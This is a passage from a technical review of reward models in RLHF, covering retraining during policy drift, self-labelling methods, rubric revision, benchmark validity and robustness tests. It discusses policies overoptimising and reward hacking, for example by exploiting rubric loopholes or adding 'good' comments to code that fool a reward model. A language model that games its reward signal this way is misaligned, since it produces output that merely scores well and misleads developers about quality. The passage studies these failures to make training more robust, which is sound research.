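Restarting each round's policy from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. When each policy continued from the previous one, it overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves few different responses to select from during training. Starting each policy partway between the previous round's starting and final weights improved results steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised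 badly did not recover.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, obtained good results by continuing from the latest policy. The KL weight in their main comparison was 0.05, which is 500 times as large, so each round probably ended before the policy had deteriorated much. If so, continuing from the latest policy is safe only when each round stops early enough.

### Labels from the model itself

Fresh human labels are expensive, so some methods let the models label their own responses. A reward model's opinion of a single pair contains nothing that the model doesn't already know. Let $\Delta$ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let $p$ be the probability that the first response receives the winning label. The expected loss on the pair changes with $\Delta$ at the rate

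$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta}=\sigma(\Delta)-p$$

If the labels are sampled from the reward model's own predicted probabilities, $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ and the expected update is zero. If the label always favors the higher-scoring response, training widens the score gap whether or not the ranking is right. Self-labelling can therefore help only if it uses other information, or if reinforcing the distinctions the model already makes happens to improve its scores elsewhere.

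*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) uses agreement between a policy's responses to retrain the reward model. Its better-performing version samples ten responses to each instruction from a trained policy and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. The method adds these pairs to 10,000 existing comparisons, refits the reward model and trains a new policy from the same starting point as the first.

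With LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% with ordinary PPO to 50.2%. Those figures come from simulated annotators and judges. With human annotators and judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%, but on 805 instructions a gain that small could be chance.

The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated annotators only 59% of the time. Labels from the reward model's scores on two responses agreed 56% of the time, and labels from the policy's own judgement agreed 52% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote among about 80 labels with 59% accuracy would be right 95% of the time, so weak labels can be useful in large numbers. But like ensemble members, the labels can share errors. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels could easily strengthen a bias towards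 longer responses.

The method also assumes that the most common answer is the best, which suits questions with one right answer. Responses to a request for a five-word sentence about someone's day rarely match, so the filter tends to discard such prompts. The reward model then gets few new labels on open-ended tasks, where a policy can drift the most.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, which updates the reward model throughout the policy's training. SAVE labels each response by comparing its score with an anchor, the expected average score of the current policy's responses to that prompt. A second output of the reward model, the value head, predicts this average from the prompt alone. Before training the policy, the researchers freeze the rest of the reward model and fit the value head to the average scores of sampled responses.

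At each step, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and SAVE subtracts the anchor $V$ from each response's score $R(y)$. It discards responses too close to the anchor, with a threshold that falls to zero as training proceeds, and also discards prompts whose remaining responses all fall on one side. Let $Y^+$ be the $n$ remaining responses above the anchor and $Y^-$ those below it. The reward model then minimises

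$$-\frac1n\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{R(y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{R(y)}}$$

With one response on each side, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for two comparisons, one in which the higher-scoring response beats an imaginary response of average quality, and one in which that imaginary response beats the lower-scoring response. SAVE then refits the value head to the group's new average, rescores the responses and updates the policy.

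In larger groups, the first term also pulls the scores above the anchor towards each other. For example, if two responses score 5 and 2 and the anchor is 1, the update lowers the 5 and raises the 2. SAVE can therefore reduce an extreme score, but it never labels an overrated response as worse than average. If only one response is above the anchor, the update always raises its score.

Wang and colleagues started from an open reward model with 3 billion parameters and trained it alongside two different policies. They report its average accuracy on six benchmarks:

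| Reward model | With Qwen2.5-3B as policy | With Qwen3-4B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest score labelled as beating lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE's approach with the group's average as anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gains are small, and responses from a changing policy account for only 0.3 to 0.8 points of them. With the smaller policy, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 67.5 on the benchmark that tests agreement with preferences. These benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses.

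The policies' win rates provide some indirect evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the larger policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-5.2 was 51.7% after training with a fixed reward model and 53.3% after training alongside SAVE. For the smaller policy, the adjusted win rate rose from 16.3% to 17.9% with SAVE, but the unadjusted rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6%. This pattern would fit a policy that wrote shorter answers, which would be evidence against the worry that SAVE must reinforce a bias towards length.

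A broader objection is that a reward model that labels its own training data can entrench its errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of correcting them. SAVE's filter protects against uncertain labels, but overoptimisation tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates by a wide margin, and those pass the filter.

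The seven-point loss with the group's average as anchor shows that self-labelling can easily fail, probably because some responses always fall below their group's average, even when all of them are good. A value head trained on many groups can place a uniformly good group entirely above the anchor, and SAVE then discards that group. But the value head also learns from the reward model's scores, so it doesn't help if responses throughout the policy's output come to share a trait that the reward model overrates.

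### New responses without new labels

Another approach uses the policy's responses only to choose which old labeled comparisons to retrain the reward model on. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, selected those that most resembled the current policy's responses. In each of two rounds, they retrained the reward model on 2,000 of these comparisons, then continued training the policy, GPT-2 Medium (a small early language model).

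The experiments tested four selection rules. After one round, the resulting policies won 50% to 56% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random comparisons. After two rounds they won 53% to 59%, but by then their reward models had been trained on up to twice as much data. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 comparisons, two of the four won 55% and the other two won 41%. The rule that did best against the small baseline was one of the two that lost to the large one, so the results don't show that similar comparisons can replace a larger dataset.

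*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) presents DIAL, which changes how the reward model represents responses. One output of the network learns from the old comparisons to score responses. Another, the critic, estimates how much the network's internal features differ between the old labelled responses and the new unlabelled ones. Training adjusts the network to shrink this difference while still fitting the old labels. DIAL aims to make the network represent an accurate answer the same way whichever policy wrote it.

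The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a unit change in a response's position can change its score by at most $K$, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* derives the bound

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}\le\epsilon_{\text{old}}+\frac{K}{2}W$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response in a pair. Matching the features is useful only if they have the same relation to quality in the old and new responses. Suppose half of the old responses are accurate but only a tenth of the new ones are. If the two sets of features match exactly, the scores have the same distribution, so they can't show that the policy has become worse. Some inaccurate new responses must then have the same features as accurate old ones. The paper acknowledges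 that the network can match features incorrectly in this way.

In the paper's RLHF experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model learned when to refuse requests. The 227 prompts included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. This is an easy case for matching features, because the true reward depended only on whether the model complied or refused.

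The paper's other experiments tested transfer between kinds of text, and DIAL's benefit depended on how different the two kinds were. A reward model trained on formal rewrites of legal-advice posts ranked 71% of pairs of the original posts correctly. DIAL raised this to 76%, almost matching the 77% reached by training on labels for the original posts. When a reward model trained on short fragments of student essays scored whole essays, DIAL raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labels for whole essays gave 0.86. If policy drift behaves in the same way, DIAL could replace new labels after a small change in the policy but not after a large one.

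A second version of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* also needs no new labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model to keep the information they share. This removes superficial differences in wording, but it could also remove differences in quality. Only the loss on the old comparisons counteracts that. This version reached a win rate of 49.1% with simulated judges, compared with 50.2% for the version with synthetic labels.

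### Rewriting the reward criteria

Some developers give a language model written criteria, called a rubric, and use its judgements as rewards instead of fitting a reward model to comparisons. Rubric-based rewards can also fail as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises the whole scoring system during training.

Every five training steps, an agent called the designer examines recent responses and their scores. It looks for responses that score highly without being good, failures the criteria don't mention, and scores too similar to guide training. It then proposes several revisions, which may change the criteria, how each one is scored, or how the scores combine. For example, if a story contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its overall score, while a separate penalty for unsupported claims lowers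 it reliably.

EvoRS applies the current scoring system and each proposed revision to the same recent responses. It adopts the revision that best corrects the failures without disturbing the scores of good responses or hiding differences between responses to the same prompt. If no revision helps, it keeps the current system. The new information comes from the designer agent's reading of the responses, so EvoRS depends on this agent to recognise failures that the scoring system missed.

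Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge that applied the rubrics. Three other language models assessed the finished policies. A separate audit measured how often responses contained known patterns of reward hacking, such as exploiting a loophole in the criteria:

| Reward system | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
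|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics written from pairs of responses | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

EvoRS had only a small advantage in writing, but it was the only method that improved on the starting policy in role-play. When the designer could change only the criteria, role-play quality dropped to 61.2, so most of the role-play gain depended on changing how the system calculated scores.

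Li and colleagues also trained a policy from the beginning using the final scoring system from an EvoRS run, unchanged. Quality was 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in role-play, about the same as with the fixed general rubric. This supports a strong form of the moving-policy view, since even a system that included all the revisions did not work well throughout training.

In SAVE, by contrast, Wang and colleagues used the final, fixed reward model to train a new policy, which did better on five of six measures than the policy trained alongside the changing reward model. The results may differ because SAVE makes small adjustments to a general scorer, which can help at any stage of training, while EvoRS adds rules for failures that appear at a particular stage. Rules written for a late policy may do little to distinguish the responses of an early one.

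## Benchmark and robustness studies of reward models

Retraining a reward model for every run takes labels and computation, so many developers download one and leave it unchanged. They often choose it by its accuracy on a public benchmark. The best known, RewardBench, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. These responses come from various language models rather than from the developer's own policy. If a reward model only has to be consistent over the responses the policy generates, a high score is weak evidence that it will train that policy well.

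### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared a policy optimised for the copy with one optimised for the true reward. If optimising for the true reward raised it by 2 points and optimising for the copy raised it by 1.5, the copy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

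The copies' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy explained about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively, so reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The copies differed only in random label noise. Real reward models also differ in their systematic biases, so the correlation may well be weaker in practice.

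Wen and colleagues then replaced the benchmark's responses with responses from the starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If the on-policy view is right, this should have improved the predictions. The rank correlation rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO, which could be chance, and fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-$n$.

The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Pairs of a middling and a poor response gave the best predictions for best-of-$n$, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response gave the best for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge better responses correctly. This fits the moving-policy view, because a sample from the starting policy contains few of the responses the trained policy will write.

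*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Average accuracy on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-$n$ performance. To measure this performance, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-following model, on seven tests that included maths, coding and factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar trend for code and maths. A reward model's accuracy on responses from many models is therefore a good guide to how well it selects among one policy's responses.

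The results for PPO were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, with averages near 60.3.

That holds only for reward models built from the policy's own model lineage and trained on similar prompts. When either differed, performance dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. The difference in lineage could be small, since the Tulu policy and the Llama Instruct models behind some of the failing reward models are both fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures exclude any later decline from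 overoptimisation.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with RLHF results. A benchmark can rule out bad reward models, but it is much less useful for choosing among good ones for reinforcement learning.

### Reward variance

Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. This may explain why a reward model that selects well can train a policy badly. Razin and colleagues develop the point from their definition of accuracy. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses, the accuracy of a reward model $\hat r$ is

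$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(\hat r)=\Pr_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the true reward. The size of each gap has no effect on this number. Reward variance measures the gaps, and does so on the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

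Two reward models can both rank a good answer above a bad one but differ greatly in the variance of their scores. If a policy writes the two answers equally often, scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.52 and 0.50 have a variance of 0.0001.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

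The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. In the example, the bound is about 14 times as long for the reward model with the closer scores. If nearly every response the policy writes scores close to the average, each policy-gradient update is tiny. The proof also shows that the updates can't grow quickly later, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

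If a reward model's scores are too close together everywhere, a developer can compensate by rescaling them, since multiplying all scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100. Rescaling helps less when the model separates responses widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, or when it mainly separates responses that the policy never writes.

Two further theorems concern an idealised policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. For any starting policy, some reward model ranks every response correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Another reward model misranks almost every pair but still trains the policy quickly at first, because it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. Ranking all possible responses correctly is therefore not enough for efficient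 training.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose two responses, $a$ and $b$, are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to $a$ and another only to $b$. A policy that sometimes writes $a$ but almost never $b$ learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes $b$ but almost never $a$. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't reflect this difference.

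To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of comparison. One kind came from the starting policy, and the other from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the reward models compared as follows:

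| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with closer scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

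The perfectly accurate model with closer scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and it could then fall.

After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's responses and $-0.51$ with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including an artificial one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary models identically,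 so those five can't show which property mattered. The artificial model is better evidence for variance because it changes the gaps between rewards without changing their order.

The table also suggests that training on some broader data only slightly reduces accuracy on the policy's responses. Compared with training only on those responses, using UltraFeedback pairs for a quarter of the prompts lowered accuracy on them by 0.4 points and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 points. Models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

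In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

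Variance is useful only when the gaps between scores correspond to quality. Malik and colleagues included a category of questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would have high variance but would mostly train the policy to say "red".

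### Similar prompts with different answers

The case for wider consistency starts from errors that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, call a reward model consistent if its scores match each response to the right prompt. They built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of prompts with similar wording and different answers. One prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, for example, and the other for those in additive models. With prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their correct responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, the two conditions are

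$$\hat r(x_A,y_A)>\hat r(x_A,y_B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r(x_A,y_A)>\hat r(x_B,y_A)$$

Reward models based on LLaMA-7B met the condition on responses 53.6% of the time and the condition on prompts 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored about 82% on both, although this estimate comes from three of the researchers judging 100 examples.

The result for prompts is less alarming than it looks, because training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant free for each prompt. A reward model could rank all responses to every prompt correctly and still do no better than chance on this test. The result for responses is a real failure, because it concerns two responses to one prompt. A policy would also produce some of these wrong responses. A chatbot could easily answer the question about subtractive colours with red, green and blue. It is much less likely to summarise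 the wrong news article, as in the examples from the summarisation dataset.

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that need little extra computation. One replaces some training responses with versions that use synonyms, and the other averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised the results to 57.3% for responses and 54.1% for prompts. Training on examples in the test's format raised them to 64.2% and 62.9%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 75.9% with the two remedies and to 76.6% with the test-format training, so a standard benchmark would hardly have shown the difference.

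To test whether this affects the policy, the researchers trained one LLaMA-7B policy with a standard reward model and another with the reward model trained on contrasting examples. Human raters judged the policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The average usefulness rating was 50.9% for the first policy and 57.8% for the second, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. This supports wider consistency, but the researchers report no control in which the reward model received the same amount of further training on ordinary comparisons. They also didn't test policies trained with the two remedies that need less computation.

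### Reworded and incomplete inputs

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested consistency in the sense that texts with the same content get the same score. It applied 28 changes to RewardBench examples, none of which should alter which response is better. Some were templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitated natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest targeted code, maths or safety. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and often fell below chance under the more adversarial changes. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

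One of the changes exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In every maths example, the correct solution put its answer in a box and the incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its high score had come from recognising the format.

For a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, average accuracy across the changes fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone cost about 5 points in each case. To reduce these losses, they added a term to the reward model's loss that penalises different scores for a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

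$$\big(\hat r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is a human rating and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The new reward model scored 82.6% on the altered chat examples and 69.1% on the altered reasoning examples, even though it was trained only on paraphrases. Its accuracy on the original chat examples fell by 3 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same tests to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

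The penalty also improved the responses that the reward model selected. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, either as the output or for further training, the version with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so part of the advantage might reflect that model's biases. Some gain is expected, though, because noise from wording makes selection less accurate. If that noise has half the standard deviation of true quality, and both are normally distributed, best-of-$n$ sampling achieves only about 89% of the improvement that noiseless scores would give.

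Other tests remove part of the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate whether a maths solution is correct. (They are not the team behind *RLHF and IIA*.) They sampled solutions from a policy, altered what the reward model received, and measured how well it still selected solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks:

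| Input to the reward model | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| Question removed | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| First half of solution removed | 32.2% | 65.5% |
| Second half of solution removed | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| Question swapped for another | 24.0% | 65.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they answer the question. Removing the question caused only a small loss, which fits this conclusion, but solutions often restate enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it. With the Llama policy, the loss was also a sizable share of the gain from selection, about 3 of 10 points. The whole gain disappeared when the reward model received the wrong question, so the reward model does use the question.

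In another test, the researchers changed the numbers in the question, and the scores changed more than when the question was missing. A good reward model should behave this way, since a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. But the researchers measured only the size of each change, so their results don't establish whether the scores fell.

Only some of these failures could affect a given training run. A policy chooses its own wording and answer format, and it can learn to write shorter solutions, so it can run into weaknesses in those areas from the start. In one test on code, Wu and colleagues added the comment "good" after each line of the worse program and "bad" after each line of the better one. A policy would rarely write such comments at first, but training would make them common if they raised the score enough. Encoding a prompt in a cipher or deleting it may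 reveal how a reward model works, but the policy doesn't write the prompts, so neither change can distort training when the prompts are intact.

### Reward models that serve many policies

A reward model used for a single training run has to be right about the responses one policy writes during that run. Each additional policy has its own habits and mistakes, and training may change it in a different direction. Suppose each policy has a 10% chance of finding and exploiting a serious error in the reward model. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten policies will do so. The developer also can't correct the reward model with new comparisons from policies that don't exist yet.

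A reward model that is accurate over a wider range of responses may still not suit every policy, because its scores must also vary enough across each policy's responses. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

A reward model used to evaluate finished systems has to score diverse outputs from many language models, as Wu and colleagues point out. If it scores boxed answers too highly, it will favour systems that use them. In a training run where every response already has a box, the same bias has no effect.

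Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which may come from many models and from people. The set of responses is fixed, so filtering doesn't search for errors as reinforcement learning does, but strict selection still magnifies rare mistakes. Suppose a developer keeps the top-scoring 1% of responses, and 0.1% of the pool is a kind of bad response that the reward model scores above the cut-off. That kind then makes up 10% of the data the developer keeps.

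A single cut-off for all prompts also requires scores to be comparable between prompts. The prompt condition in Contrast Instructions comes close to testing this. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the best responses to each prompt, or by fitting the reward model to ratings on a common scale.
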